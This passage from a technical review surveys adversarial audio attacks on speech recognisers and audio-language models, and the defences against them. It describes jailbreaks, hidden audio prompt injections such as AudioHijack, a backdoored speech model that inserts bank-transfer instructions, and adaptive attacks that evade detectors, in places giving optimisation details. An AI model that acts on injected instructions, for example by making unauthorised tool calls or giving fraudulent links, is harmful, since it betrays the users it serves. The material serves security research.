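Their explanation is that the end token has no real sound. Different models have to learn roughly the same sound for "zoo", but nothing in the training data fixes a sound for "end of text". To test this, they compared each token's position in a model's internal representation with the positions of ordinary words. Between the tiny and base English-only models, the end token's position differed by 12.1, compared with an average of 3.5 for tokens that have a sound. But for three pairs of multilingual models, including tiny and medium, the difference was within the normal range and the attack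 still did not transfer, so the explanation is plausible but incomplete.

The attack is also fragile. When Liao and colleagues repeated it on Whisper-small, it raised the WER to 99.5%, but filtering out high frequencies before recognition brought the WER down to 7.5%, close to the 4.8% for clean speech. They did not test whether an attacker could adapt the sound to the filter.

### Making Whisper translate

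Raina and Gales (2024), in *Controlling Whisper*, used the same approach to change Whisper's task. The application sets the task token to "transcribe", but the attacker adds a sound that makes Whisper translate anyway. To train this sound, they first ran Whisper in translation mode to get an English translation of each recording. They then adjusted the sound to make that translation as likely as possible in transcription mode.

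They attacked only the medium model, because smaller ones translate too poorly. The table gives results for French speech. The third column is the average probability that the output is English, according to a language detector. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a human one, and higher is better.

| Added sound | Length | Output in English | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, transcribing | – | 0% | 0.4 |
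| Weak | 0.64 s | 42.9% | 8.6 |
| Medium | 0.64 s | 62.4% | 11.0 |
| Strong | 5.12 s | 98.2% | 17.5 |
| None, translating | – | 100% | 17.4 |

The weak sound had the same limits on length and loudness as the one that mutes Whisper. The medium sound could have ten times the amplitude. The strong sound had an amplitude limit of 2 on a scale where samples normally lie between −1 and 1, so its loudness was effectively unrestricted. Anyone in the room would hear it as five seconds of noise.

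A stronger sound made the attack work on more recordings, but each recording was still either fully translated or unaffected. The strong attack also worked on German, Russian and Korean, with at least 95% of the output in English, although the translations were worse than Whisper's normal ones. For Russian, 167 translations began with the words "however, it is clear that", which happened only once without the attack. Whisper apparently transcribed the attack sound itself as these words.

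This attack shows that the audio can change what Whisper does, not just supply the content, even though the application sets tokens to control the model's behavior. The tokens and the audio are inputs to the same network, and a strong enough signal in one can outweigh the other. Setting the language in advance may therefore offer less protection than it seems to, though nobody appears to have tested an attack that overrides the language token this way.

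Older recognisers had fewer targets of this kind. DeepSpeech could only transcribe, so an attacker could not switch it to another task. Some attention-based recognisers had an end token, which probably explains why the universal perturbation described earlier could make one write "thank you" and stop. Whisper shares that weakness, and attackers can also target its language and task tokens.

### Predicting what a speaker will say

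The sounds above are the same for every recording. An attack on live speech could do more damage if it were tailored to the words it disrupts, but the speaker has not said them yet. In *Hearing the Unspoken*, the attacker transcribes the first few seconds of speech and uses Llama 3, a language model from Meta, to predict the next words. A small network then uses the audio, the transcript and the prediction to make a three-second perturbation for the speech that follows.

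The main target was wav2vec 2.0, at an SNR of 20 dB. After one second of audio, the attack raised the WER from 2% to 35.6%. The same network without any text raised it to 15.2%, and an ordinary gradient attack with access to the whole recording raised it to 17.0%. The perturbation covered only part of each recording, so many words were not attacked.

The 35.6% assumes that the perturbation starts the moment the attacker stops listening, but making it took about 0.6 seconds on average. With a more realistic delay, most of the advantage disappears. These are the average WERs over four listening times, from one to four seconds:

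| Delay | With text | Without text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9% | 15.6% |
| 0.5 s | 19.2% | 17.1% |
| 1 s | 17.0% | 14.2% |

A text input seems to help the attack, but the accuracy of the language model's prediction probably does not matter. When the researchers gave the network a transcript of the words that actually came next, the attack with no delay became weaker at every listening time. After one second of listening, the WER fell from 35.6% to 23.5%.

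The attack's perturbations, made for wav2vec 2.0, raised the WER of HuBERT, a similar model, to as much as 19%, but Whisper-small stayed within about 1.5 percentage points of its normal 4%. *Hearing the Unspoken* attributes Whisper's resistance to its decoder, which can use context to correct a damaged sound, and to its different training and front end. These differences do not block every attack. The feature-based examples that Liao and colleagues made on Whisper-small transferred to wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT.

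Those feature-based examples are probably a greater threat in practice. Liao and colleagues played 100 of them through a loudspeaker and recorded them on phones, and the recogniser's WER was 78.2%, compared with 7.5% for ordinary speech played the same way. Ten volunteers compared clean and altered versions of the original files in pairs and heard no difference 86% of the time. When they transcribed the altered files, their WER was 5.5%. The playback test used only three speakers, and the phones faced the loudspeaker indoors, so it is weak evidence about longer distances or noisy places.

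### Newer and larger recognisers

*Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024) compared Whisper with other large recognisers, including Nvidia's Canary and Parakeet. The first column of figures gives the average rise in WER under ordinary disturbances such as noise, echoes and accents, adjusted for how much each one degrades the sound. The other columns give the rise in WER, in percentage points, under untargeted white-box attacks with SNRs from 10 to 40 dB.

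| Recogniser | Ordinary disturbances | Universal perturbation | Perturbation fitted to each recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | 13.0 | 6.2 | 53.6 |
| Whisper medium | 15.4 | 3.7 | 56.6 |
| Whisper base | 33.6 | 2.7 | 88.5 |
| Parakeet (transducer) | 15.0 | 10.9 | 69.1 |
| Canary | 17.5 | 14.8 | 61.7 |
| HuBERT XL | 33.5 | 13.9 | 36.8 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 42.4 | 16.6 | 31.1 |

Of the recognisers Shah and colleagues tested, wav2vec 2.0 coped worst with ordinary disturbances but was the most resistant to fitted perturbations. Even so, targeted attacks on several versions of it have succeeded every time. Shah and colleagues also attacked all the recognisers with one method, which may suit some designs better than others.

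Across all the recognisers in the study, larger models tended to be more robust, while the amount of training data mattered little. Within the Whisper family, size helped against fitted perturbations but not against universal ones, which did the least damage to the base model. Despite multilingual training, the models were less robust in other languages than in English. The fitted attack raised the large model's WER by 65.0 points on Spanish speech and 53.6 points on English.

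Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*, tested newer recognisers, including three commercial services. Their attack doesn't aim at any transcript. It changes the recording until several public speech encoders, including Whisper's, represent it as differently as possible from the original, with a penalty for exceeding the masking threshold. These are the WERs on 200 English recordings, with random noise at 15.2 dB and the attack at 17.6 dB:

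| Recogniser | Clean | Random noise | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper (used to build the attack) | 0.9% | 1.3% | 125.9% |
| Qwen3-ASR | 1.0% | 1.7% | 37.4% |
| VibeVoice-ASR | 1.4% | 3.9% | 103.9% |
| FireRed-ASR | 5.9% | 11.0% | 65.4% |
| Fun-ASR | 1.0% | 2.1% | 63.8% |
| iFlytek | 1.9% | 3.5% | 71.7% |
| Doubao | 3.0% | 2.7% | 29.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini-transcribe | 1.9% | 9.8% | 49.5% |

The gap between the effects of noise and attack is as clear here as it was for Whisper in 2022, even though the attacker had no access to seven of the eight systems. Relative to the speech, however, the perturbations had about 170 times the power of Olivier and Raj's. Results also varied with the language. On Chinese recordings, Doubao's WER was only 6.3%, while GPT-4o-mini-transcribe's rose to 60.1%.

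Qwen3-ASR passes its speech features to a large language model, which might repair errors from context. It resisted better than the other three open recognisers that the attacker had not used, but still got more than a third of the words wrong. The comparison can't separate the effect of the language model from differences in training and design. Zhang and colleagues argue that even a strong language model can do little once the features no longer represent what the speaker said. A language model can use the rest of the sentence to choose between "their" and "there", but that context helps much less when it is wrong too.

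## Attacks on language models that listen

The recognisers in the last section only transcribe speech, even when they contain a language model. An audio-language model can also answer questions about a recording, hold a conversation and operate other software. An attacker who alters the recording may therefore change what the model does as well as what it transcribes.

### How sound reaches the language model

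A language model works on a sequence of vectors, one for each piece of text. Unless a separate recogniser transcribes the speech first, the sound itself has to go into this sequence. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two main ways to do this.

Models with continuous features use an encoder, often Whisper's, to turn the recording into feature vectors. A small network called an adapter then converts these into the same form as the text vectors. Every step is differentiable, so an attacker with the weights can compute gradients from the model's answer back to the waveform.

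Models with discrete tokens round the features off first. They compare each feature vector e with a fixed list of vectors c₁, …, c_K and keep only the number of the nearest one:

z = the k for which ‖e − c_k‖ is smallest.

The language model has a vocabulary entry for each of these numbers, just as it does for each piece of text. A few hybrid models use both tokens and continuous features.

In all these designs, the model predicts its next word from everything in the sequence, including the developer's instructions, the user's request and the audio. Audio can be an instruction, such as a spoken question, or data, such as a meeting to summarise, and the model has no dependable way to tell them apart. A model with tools calls one by writing structured text that other software carries out. Carlini and Wagner made DeepSpeech write a sentence of their choice, and the same control over the output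 of a model with tools can be enough to send an email.

### When the user is the attacker

In a jailbreak, the user tries to get an answer the model should refuse to give. The user controls the whole input and has nobody to hide the attack from, so it doesn't matter how odd the audio sounds.

*Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Li Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open models on 100 harmful requests converted to speech. The models complied with 7.1% of the plain requests. Wrapping the request in a story or role-play raised this to 37.6%. Varying the language, accent, emotion and speed of the voice raised it to 45.8%, although that attack counted as a success if any of several versions worked. Standing instructions that warned the models reduced the average success rate over five attacks from 28.0% to 7.7%, but the models then refused 46.1% of harmless requests, up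 from 17.1%.

A perturbation can have a similar effect without changing the words. In *Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran an existing attack on the open model Qwen2-Audio with 520 harmful requests. An automatic judge found that the model complied with 0.8% of the unaltered recordings and 76.7% of the altered ones. One person's check of a sample suggested that the judge had missed some successes and the true figure was nearer 87%. Removing the highest of the perturbation's eight frequency bands cut the success rate to 5.4%. But in a pilot with 20 requests, perturbations rebuilt with only about half of the time-frequency points still had a success rate of 86%. An attacker who expects a filter may therefore be able to work around it.

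### When someone else alters the recording

In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker targets the user by hiding an instruction in material that the user gives the assistant, such as a podcast or a recorded meeting. The attacker cannot see or change the user's request. Because the user may listen to the recording, any change to it has to be hard to notice.

The assistant's response doesn't have to break any safety rule. Sending an email is harmful here only because the user never asked for it, so training a model to refuse harmful requests gives little protection.

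Hou, He and colleagues tested five models in four scenarios for *Evaluating Robustness of Large Audio Language Models to Audio Injection* and found that the models differed a lot in how they handled malicious audio. Chen and Wang's group knew of only one earlier study in which a third party used adversarial sounds to inject instructions. That study gave a few examples on two models, with perturbations that people could hear.

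### How AudioHijack works

The group's own attack, AudioHijack, makes the model write text chosen by the attacker, called the target response, rather than hiding a spoken command in the recording. The target response may be a refusal, a false statement, a link to a fraudulent website or a tool call. Because a language model continues from what it has already written, it tends to carry on as if the user had asked for that text.

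The attacker doesn't know the user's request, so the optimisation covers many of them:

minimise (average over requests c of ℓ(M(x̂, c), r)) + α · D + β · max(κ − W, 0).

Here x̂ is the altered recording, M is the model, r is the target response and ℓ is the model's loss for that response. D measures how unnatural the alteration is, and α and β set the weight of each penalty. The average is another case of expectation over transformation, taken over different requests instead of different rooms.

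When a language model predicts each word, it gives attention weights to the earlier parts of the sequence. These weights add up to one, so more weight on the user's request leaves less for the audio. Chen and colleagues noticed that in failed attacks the model gave the audio too little weight. The last term therefore adds a penalty whenever W, the audio's average share of attention, falls below κ.

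On Voxtral-Mini, a small model from the French company Mistral, perturbations trained on one typed and one spoken request produced the intended behaviour 18% to 65% of the time when the request changed. Perturbations trained on many requests did so at least 77% of the time, and the attention term contributed 1 to 14 percentage points of that.

Discrete tokens need an extra step because the rounding blocks the gradient. Suppose the two nearest vectors are at distances of 0.4 and 0.6. A small change to the sound might make these 0.45 and 0.55, but the model still picks the same vector, so the optimiser sees no effect. AudioHijack keeps the real choice when it computes the model's answer, but uses weights instead when it computes the gradient:

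w_k = exp((−‖e − c_k‖ + g_k) / τ) / Σ_j exp((−‖e − c_j‖ + g_j) / τ).

The g's are random noise, and τ controls how evenly the weights spread. The paper's printed formula takes the logarithm of a negative distance, which is undefined, but its text describes the version used here. Without noise and with τ = 1, the weights in the example move from 55.0% and 45.0% to 52.5% and 47.5%, which gives the optimiser a direction to follow.

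AudioHijack also alters the host recording without adding noise. It cuts the recording into short segments and convolves each with a filter initialised as a real room impulse response. The optimiser then adjusts the filters, while D penalises departures from natural reverberation. The result should sound like the same recording made in a slightly echoing room.

AudioHijack's altered speech scored 3.2 on PESQ, compared with 2.2 for an ordinary added perturbation, and its SNR was about 29 dB. But both AudioHijack figures use a naturally echoing copy of the recording as the reference, so they don't measure the effect of the echo itself. Chen and colleagues call the attack imperceptible but ran no listening test, and such automatic measures have misled researchers before.

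News coverage went further and called the sounds inaudible, both in Christian's *Hackers Find That Inaudible Sounds Hidden in Podcasts or Random Videos* and in OECD's *Researchers Demonstrate Inaudible Audio Attacks That Hijack AI Voice Assistants*. That description fits ultrasonic commands, but AudioHijack's changes are part of a recording that the user can hear. The OECD entry, whose text is AI-generated, also classes the work as an incident, although it was a research demonstration.

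### Results on 13 models

Chen and colleagues attacked 13 open models, of which nine used continuous features, three used discrete tokens and one was a hybrid. They fitted each perturbation to 100 requests and tested it on 100 others. Average success rates ranged from 79% to 96%, depending on the behaviour. They counted a tool call as a success only if it ran with the right arguments, and used three other language models to judge whether the other behaviours had occurred.

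That range combines two tests. For behaviours without tools, the averages over all 13 models were 84% to 94%. Only three of the models could use tools, and the lowest and highest figures in the range come from them. Where the table gives two figures, the researchers wrote the target response in two formats.

| Unauthorised action | Ultravox | Phi-4-Multimodal | Voxtral-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the web | 99%, 100% | 92%, 91% | 96%, 91% |
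| Download a file | 100%, 86% | 83%, 78% | 95%, 89% |
| Read the calendar, then email it | 95% | 83% | 59% |

Voxtral-Mini did best on the two-step action because it often asked the user for confirmation before sending the email.

The attack worked poorly on SpeechGPT, with success rates of 15% to 42%. Chen and colleagues attribute this to its vocabulary of 1,000 audio tokens, which gives the optimiser few ways to change what the language model receives. The other two discrete models have more than 16,300. Their explanation is plausible, but SpeechGPT was the only model with such a small vocabulary, so other features of its design could also be responsible.

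The attack also needs enough audio to alter. On Voxtral-Mini, success rates were at least 63% with a host recording of 7.5 seconds and at least 75% with ten seconds. Altering 15 seconds of a ten-minute recording made Gemma-3n, a small model from Google, behave 58% of the time as if it could not process the audio. Altering 30 seconds raised this to 89%.

### Microsoft's and Mistral's services

The researchers then took 50 examples of each behaviour that had worked on their own computers and sent them to three commercial services. These are the shares that worked again:

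| Behaviour | Microsoft, Phi-4-Multimodal | Mistral, Voxtral-Mini | Mistral, Voxtral-Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims it cannot process the audio | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refuses the request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| States a falsehood | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Gives a fraudulent link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Adopts another persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Makes an unauthorised tool call | 58% | 65% | 41% |

The first two services run close relatives of models that the researchers had on their own computers, so these results involve less transfer than they may seem to. Voxtral-Small is a harder test because it has the same audio encoder as Voxtral-Mini but a different and much larger language model. The average success rate fell from 72% to 45%. The drop was largest for fraudulent links, probably because a link has to be exactly right.

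Torp and colleagues found something similar with CLAP, where attacks carried over to systems that shared a public component. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that attacks still transfer poorly between model families. For now, an attacker using AudioHijack needs an open model closely related to the target.

They reported the weakness to both companies. According to Christian, Mistral did not respond to a request for comment from IEEE Spectrum. Microsoft replied that the study had tested the model directly, whereas developers often build models into applications, where they can add further protection. This is a fair point about the tests, but it leaves developers to deal with the problem. The code is public, but no independent group seems to have published a replication.

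### The defences it faced

Chen and colleagues tried several defences, most of them on Voxtral-Mini. Adding a warning and examples of injected instructions to the prompt lowered the attacks' success rates by less than seven percentage points for four of the six behaviours. In another defence, self-reflection, the model checked whether its answer matched the user's request. This caught 28% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of ordinary answers. It missed almost all the false refusals and false claims of being unable to process the audio, since these look like ordinary answers.

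Detectors that disturb the input also performed poorly. One hid some audio tokens and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Its equal error rate was 21% to 36%. WaveGuard, which applies distortions such as filtering to the recording, did little better than guessing. But WaveGuard normally compares transcripts, and the researchers had to replace that comparison with another signal, so this result does not test its original design.

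A detector based on attention did much better. It compares the weight that the model gives to the audio with the weight it gives to the user's request. Of its alarms, 98% were real attacks (precision), and it caught 93% of attacks (recall). When the researchers lowered κ to make the attack less conspicuous, precision fell to 90% and recall to 69%, while the attack's success rate fell by at most ten percentage points. An attacker could also optimise directly against the detector, but the researchers did not try this.

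Precision also depends on how common attacks are. If half the test recordings were adversarial, the original figures imply a false alarm for about 1.9% of ordinary recordings. If only one recording in 1,000 were adversarial, about one alarm in 21 would be real. A provider could respond to an alarm by asking the user for confirmation, but blocking every flagged recording would annoy many customers.

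Few other defences are available. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026) describes them as rudimentary and mostly aimed at jailbreaks.

### Sounds in the room, and agents that act

AudioHijack requires the attacker to alter a file before the assistant receives it, and its tests did not include playback through a loudspeaker. Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025) considered playback in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*. They had white-box access to Qwen2-Audio and optimised a few seconds of noise to make the model write sentences such as "Hey Qwen, delete my calendar events". When they fed the noise in as a file, the output matched the target sentence exactly in all ten runs of every setting. They report that the attack also works through a loudspeaker when the optimisation includes time shifts, background noise and other distortions.

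Their test was easier than AudioHijack's in one important way, because in the file experiments the noise was the model's only input and didn't have to compete with a user's request. The model also only wrote the command, and it had no access to a calendar where it could carry out a deletion.

An attacker without access to a model's weights can use speech instead of a perturbation. In *Piggybacking on Perception*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) overlaid commands on a user's speech. Some commands were on ultrasonic carriers, some were garbled, and others were audible but spoken fast or in another language. Each opened with a phrase that resembled a system notice. The attacks succeeded 69.1% of the time on average against Gemini 3 Pro, one of 11 agents tested, in a simulated environment where tool calls have no real effect. Their defence separates overlapping voices and checks whether the instructions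 come from the same speaker. It detected up to 96% of attacks but raised more false alarms when several people were talking.

Giving the language model a transcript instead of sound doesn't by itself protect the agent. In *You Are the Trigger* (2026), researchers trained a speech model to add a bank-transfer instruction to the transcript whenever a particular person spoke. All four agents that received such transcripts made harmful transfers in a sandbox. This backdoor requires tampering with the speech model, but a targeted perturbation could in principle put the same words in a transcript.

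Letting an agent act on an instruction just because it appears in the input is therefore risky. *Voice Agents* (2026), a review of the field, argues that authorisation, tool calls and changes to the agent's memory each need their own policy and audit record. Under such a policy, a request to summarise a podcast could allow the agent to read the audio but not to send email. The perturbation might still spoil the summary, but the software around the model would block the tool call regardless of the model's confidence.

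## Detectors and input filters, and the attacks that adapt to them

Blocking unauthorised tool calls limits the damage after an attack has fooled a model, but a defender can also act earlier, by filtering the perturbation out of the recording or detecting that the recording is adversarial. Most of these defences rely on a weakness that Carlini and Wagner noticed in 2018. When they added noise too faint to change the transcript of ordinary speech, the model no longer transcribed the attacker's sentence. These defences work very well against attackers who don't know about them, but most have done badly against attackers who do.

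### Transcripts that change too easily

Let C(x) be the recogniser's transcript of a recording x, and let g be a slight alteration, such as rounding the samples. An input filter uses C(g(x)) as the transcript. A detector compares the two transcripts and raises an alarm if

d(C(x), C(g(x))) > t,

where d measures the difference between two texts and t is a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more ordinary recordings.

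Filters can be very effective against simple attacks. In *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2018) rounded every audio sample to a multiple of 256. Rounding cut the success rate of the genetic attack on spoken keywords from 84% to 2.1%, while the classifier's accuracy on ordinary clips fell only from 89.2% to 89.0%. Filters were less effective at recovering whole sentences, so Yang and colleagues turned to detection.

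One detector cuts the recording instead of filtering it. The recogniser transcribes the first half on its own, and the detector compares the result with the start of the full transcript. For one ordinary recording, the full transcript began "then good bye said the rats" and the first half alone gave "then good bye said the raps", a word error rate of 17%. For an adversarial example, the full transcript began "hey google please" and the first half gave "he goes cancer", a word error rate of 100%. The attacker had optimised the recording as a whole, so the first half alone did not produce the start of the target sentence.

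Yang and colleagues' detector reached an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.936 on Common Voice and 0.930 on LibriSpeech against Carlini and Wagner's attack. AUC is the probability that a detector gives a random adversarial example a higher score than a random ordinary recording, so a perfect detector has an AUC of 1 and guessing gives 0.5. It doesn't measure how many false alarms the detector would raise at a threshold used in practice. The method needs speech long enough to cut, so they didn't use it on one-second commands.

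A defender can alter the network instead of the recording. Jayashankar, Le Roux and Moulin (2020), in *Detecting Audio Attacks on ASR Systems with Dropout Uncertainty*, ran DeepSpeech 50 times on each clip with dropout switched on, which drops a different random set of units each time. They picked the transcript closest on average to all the others and counted the single-character edits between it and each of the others. A simple classifier then used the average, spread and shape of the distribution of these counts to decide whether the clip was adversarial.

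Jayashankar and colleagues' classifier was right 96.5% of the time on Carlini and Wagner's attack and 92% of the time on a masked one, but they don't report false alarms separately. The method is also slow, because the recogniser has to process every recording 50 times.

A third option is to compare different recognisers. *Dompteur* describes a detector by Zeng and colleagues that gives the recording to several recognisers and raises an alarm if their transcripts differ too much. This works only if adversarial examples don't transfer between recognisers, which is no longer a safe assumption for those with self-supervised pretraining. The detector can also raise false alarms on noisy or accented speech, where recognisers make different mistakes.

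*WaveGuard* tested five alterations using the comparison described at the start of this section. Three are simple: rounding the samples to 6 bits, reducing the sampling rate and restoring it, and weakening very high and very low frequencies. The other two rebuild the sound from a compact description of speech. One converts the recording to an 80-band mel spectrogram and back. The other uses linear predictive coding (LPC), which predicts each sample from the 20 before it, then uses the prediction weights to resynthesise the speech from random noise.

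All five versions were at least 98.5% accurate against Carlini and Wagner's attack, and each could catch a very high share of the attacks without flagging any ordinary recording in the test. Accuracy was 95% to 100% even on the examples that Qin and colleagues had built to work in simulated rooms. Universal perturbations, which only spoil the transcript, were harder to detect, with accuracy between 83% and 92%.

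### How attackers adapt

None of these figures involves an attacker who knows about the defence. Such an attacker can include the alteration in the optimisation and minimise

ℓ(x + δ, t) + ℓ(g(x + δ), t),

where t is now the target sentence and ℓ is the recogniser's loss. If both terms become small enough, the recogniser writes the attacker's sentence with and without the alteration, and the detector finds nothing to compare.

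Some alterations, such as rounding, have no useful gradient. An attacker can use a crude approximation instead, computing the gradient as if the alteration changed nothing. Carlini and Wagner got their examples through MP3 compression this way, but the perturbation was 15 dB louder, which raised its average peak from about 3% of the recording's peak to about 16%.

If the defence is random, the attacker can use expectation over transformation, averaging the gradient over many random draws of the defence instead of over many random rooms.

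An attacker can also avoid altering whatever the detector measures. *On the Detection of Adaptive Adversarial Attacks in Speaker Verification Systems* (Chen, 2022) detects the FakeBob attack almost without error by measuring high-frequency energy in the quietest moment of a recording, but then has to consider an attacker who leaves that moment untouched.

### What happened to the detectors

Yang and colleagues tried to break their own detector. They attacked the two halves of a recording separately and joined them, but the joined recording no longer produced the target sentence. They also optimised the whole recording and its first half together. This worked fairly well when the defender cut the recording at the same point, lowering the detector's AUC to 0.607, but much less well when the defender chose the cut at random. They concluded that the detector resisted adaptive attacks.

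Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, found it suspicious that the attack often failed even with no limit on loudness. An attacker who can add unlimited noise should always succeed eventually, if only by drowning out the original. They used nearly the same attack but optimised it for cuts at a quarter, a half and three quarters of the recording at once. They made each partial transcript match the start of the final target, because matching the current transcript would conflict with the goal of producing that target.

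Every example then produced the target sentence and evaded the detector, even with random cuts. The median peak of the perturbation rose from 41 to 46 on the 16-bit scale, or about 1 dB, so evading the detector barely increased the distortion.

The dropout detector lost less accuracy to an adaptive attack. Jayashankar and colleagues built examples that had to work with and without dropout, and the detector was still 88.5% accurate. If half the clips were adversarial, this could mean that it missed 23% of the attacks, wrongly flagged 23% of the ordinary recordings, or made some mix of the two errors. The attack used a dropout rate of 5%, while the detector used 10%. They report that an attack at 10% was nearly impossible, but they don't report averaging the gradient over many dropout patterns at each step, so a better attack might succeed.

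The obvious adaptive attack on a defence that checks whether recognisers agree is to minimise the sum of their losses, as Olivier and colleagues did with two surrogates. Some evidence from image classifiers suggests that adding models doesn't help much. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a defence in which three networks vote on the label. They averaged the networks' outputs, followed the gradient of the average for 100 steps and reduced the accuracy to 1.5%.

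*WaveGuard* includes its own adaptive attack on DeepSpeech. The table shows the detector's accuracy against Carlini and Wagner's attack, then against an adaptive attack whose perturbations peak at no more than 500. The last column gives the average peak of the perturbations that reduced the detector's accuracy to 50%. Without a detector, the attack needed a peak of 81.

| Alteration | Unaware attacker | Adaptive attacker, peak up to 500 | Peak that defeated the detector |
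|---|---|---|---|
| Weakening high and low frequencies | 99.5% | 50.0% | 92 |
| Rounding to 6 bits | 98.5% | 50.0% | 215 |
| Reducing the sampling rate | 100% | 50.0% | 342 |
| LPC | 100% | 86.0% | 2,167 |
| Mel spectrogram and back | 100% | 95.5% | 2,461 |

The second row shows that the first column can be very misleading. The test used 100 ordinary recordings and 100 adversarial ones, so 98.5% accuracy means the detector made three mistakes and caught at least 97 of the attacks. The adaptive test differed only in what the attacker knew, but the detector made 100 mistakes. Because the ordinary recordings and the threshold were the same, at most three of these were false alarms, and at least 97 were missed attacks. The detection rate therefore fell from at least 97% to at most 3%.

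Getting past the rounding increased the attack's distortion by about 9 dB. Rounding 16-bit samples to 6 bits leaves 64 levels, 1,024 apart if they are evenly spaced. A sample of 500 rounds to 0 and a sample of 530 rounds to 1,024, so a perturbation of 30 can change the rounded value by 1,024. The attacker only needs to find samples that are already close to a rounding boundary.

Making the perturbation louder isn't enough to defeat the detector; the attacker has to optimise it to withstand the detector's alteration of the audio. The LPC and mel detectors still classified at least 98% of clips correctly when examples made for undefended DeepSpeech were amplified until the perturbation's peak was more than half the recording's.

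Rebuilding the speech held up best because the perturbation has to survive in the features that describe the speech. An attacker could still defeat both versions, but the perturbations peaked at 15% to 18% of the recording's peak, which a listener would easily hear.

### Making the attacker audible

*Dompteur* tries to ensure that any successful perturbation is loud enough for people to notice. It assumes that nobody can block every attack, because an attacker who controls the input can always replace the recording with the spoken command. A recogniser that rejected that command would also reject users who spoke it.

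They modified Kaldi in two ways. A filter first computes the masking threshold H of the incoming sound and deletes every part of the spectrum whose level is at or below

H + Φ,

where Φ is a safety margin in decibels. A second filter keeps only frequencies between 200 and 7,000 Hz. The researchers then retrained the recogniser on filtered speech, so that it learned to do without the missing parts. Ordinary Kaldi does use them, since its WER rose from 5.9% to 8.7% when the researchers filtered its input without retraining it.

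The masked attack by Schönherr and colleagues failed completely against the new system because the filter removed the parts of the audio where the attack hides its perturbation. The researchers then tested an attacker who knew the filters fully and calculated gradients through them. The target phrase was "send secret financial report", and they tried four step sizes and kept the successful example with the quietest perturbation. The last column gives the SNR averaged over short segments of the successful examples.

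| System | Successful attacks | Average SNR |
|---|---|---|
| Kaldi, ordinary perturbation | 50 of 50 | 5.8 dB |
| Kaldi, masked perturbation | 37 of 50 | 8.7 dB |
| Filtered, Φ = 0 dB | 50 of 50 | 3.4 dB |
| Filtered, Φ = 6 dB | 46 of 50 | −4.7 dB |
| Filtered, Φ = 9 dB | 27 of 50 | −7.1 dB |
| Filtered, Φ = 12 dB | 2 of 50 | −15.6 dB |
| Filtered, Φ = 14 dB | 0 of 50 | – |

The paper's headline result is that the filters forced attackers to add 24.33 dB more noise on average. That figure compares the masked attack on Kaldi with the results at a 12 dB margin, where only two attacks succeeded. With no margin, the difference is about 5 dB and every attack still works. The margin also reduces accuracy. The WER on ordinary speech was 5.9% for unmodified Kaldi, 6.1% for the filtered system with no margin, and 7.8% with a 14 dB margin.

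In a listening test, 355 people recruited online rated the sound quality of examples made for Kaldi and for three versions of the filtered system. They rated the examples for the filtered system clearly worse, but they could compare each clip with the original.

The defence also depends on somebody hearing the attack, so it suits a phone in its owner's hand better than a smart speaker in an empty room or a service that transcribes uploads automatically.

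### When a failed attack proves little

An adaptive attack can fail because the defence is strong or because the attack is poor. *WaveGuard* first attacked its LPC detector with the crude approximation that had worked for MP3. The detector caught every example, even when perturbations were allowed to be louder than the speech, and that result alone would have made LPC look unbreakable. *WaveGuard* then attacked the same detector using a version of LPC that could supply real gradients, and a perturbation with a peak of 2,167 evaded it.

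The choice of attack also affects how much extra distortion seems necessary to defeat a filter. When Yang and colleagues attacked rounding to multiples of 256, they made the perturbation itself a multiple of 256. This attack always succeeded on Common Voice but raised the average distortion from −36 to −9 dB. The attack in *WaveGuard* defeated much coarser rounding with about 9 dB of added distortion, because it could move samples just across a rounding boundary instead of by a whole step.

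Tramèr and colleagues found the same problem throughout the field. Using existing techniques, they broke 13 published defences, although nearly all the original papers had included an adaptive attack. Yang and colleagues' defence was the only one of the 13 for audio. One image defence had kept 48% accuracy under an attack of only ten steps. Larger steps lowered accuracy to 26%, and running the attack for 250 steps lowered it to 10%. Repeating the attack and adding a different kind reduced accuracy to zero.

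They advise attacking the whole defence, starting with the simplest loss that could work, and checking that a lower loss means a more successful attack. The evaluator should also run the attack until it stops improving and try methods that don't use gradients. Some results should arouse suspicion, such as an attack that fails even with no limit on the size of the perturbation, or an adaptive attack that barely beats one designed without knowledge of the defence.

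The second warning sign appears in recent work on neural codecs. Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026), in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, passed recordings through a codec before recognition. These codecs describe each piece of sound in stages. At each stage the codec picks the nearest entry from a list, called a codebook, and passes on what is left over:

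r_(k+1) = r_k − Q_k(r_k),

where r_k is the input to stage k and Q_k(r_k) is the entry it picks. If the value is 7.3 and the first codebook contains 0, 5 and 10, the codec picks 5 and passes on 2.3. If the second contains −2, 0 and 2, it picks 2 and passes on 0.3. With few stages the speech suffers, while with many stages more of the perturbation survives.

The table gives the WER of a small Whisper model under untargeted attacks. In the first column, the attacker ignores the codec and can change each sample by up to 0.001, on a scale where the recording peaks at 1. In the second, the attacker knows about the codec, computes the gradient as if the codec changed nothing, and can change each sample by up to 0.005. On clean speech without a codec, the WER is 5.3%.

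| Codec | Unaware attack, 0.001 | Adaptive attack, 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5% | – |
| MP3 | 19.6% | 59.2% |
| Opus | 19.2% | 21.9% |
| EnCodec (neural) | 10.5% | 7.1% |
| DAC (neural) | 11.1% | 7.0% |
| Mimi (neural) | 8.9% | 7.0% |

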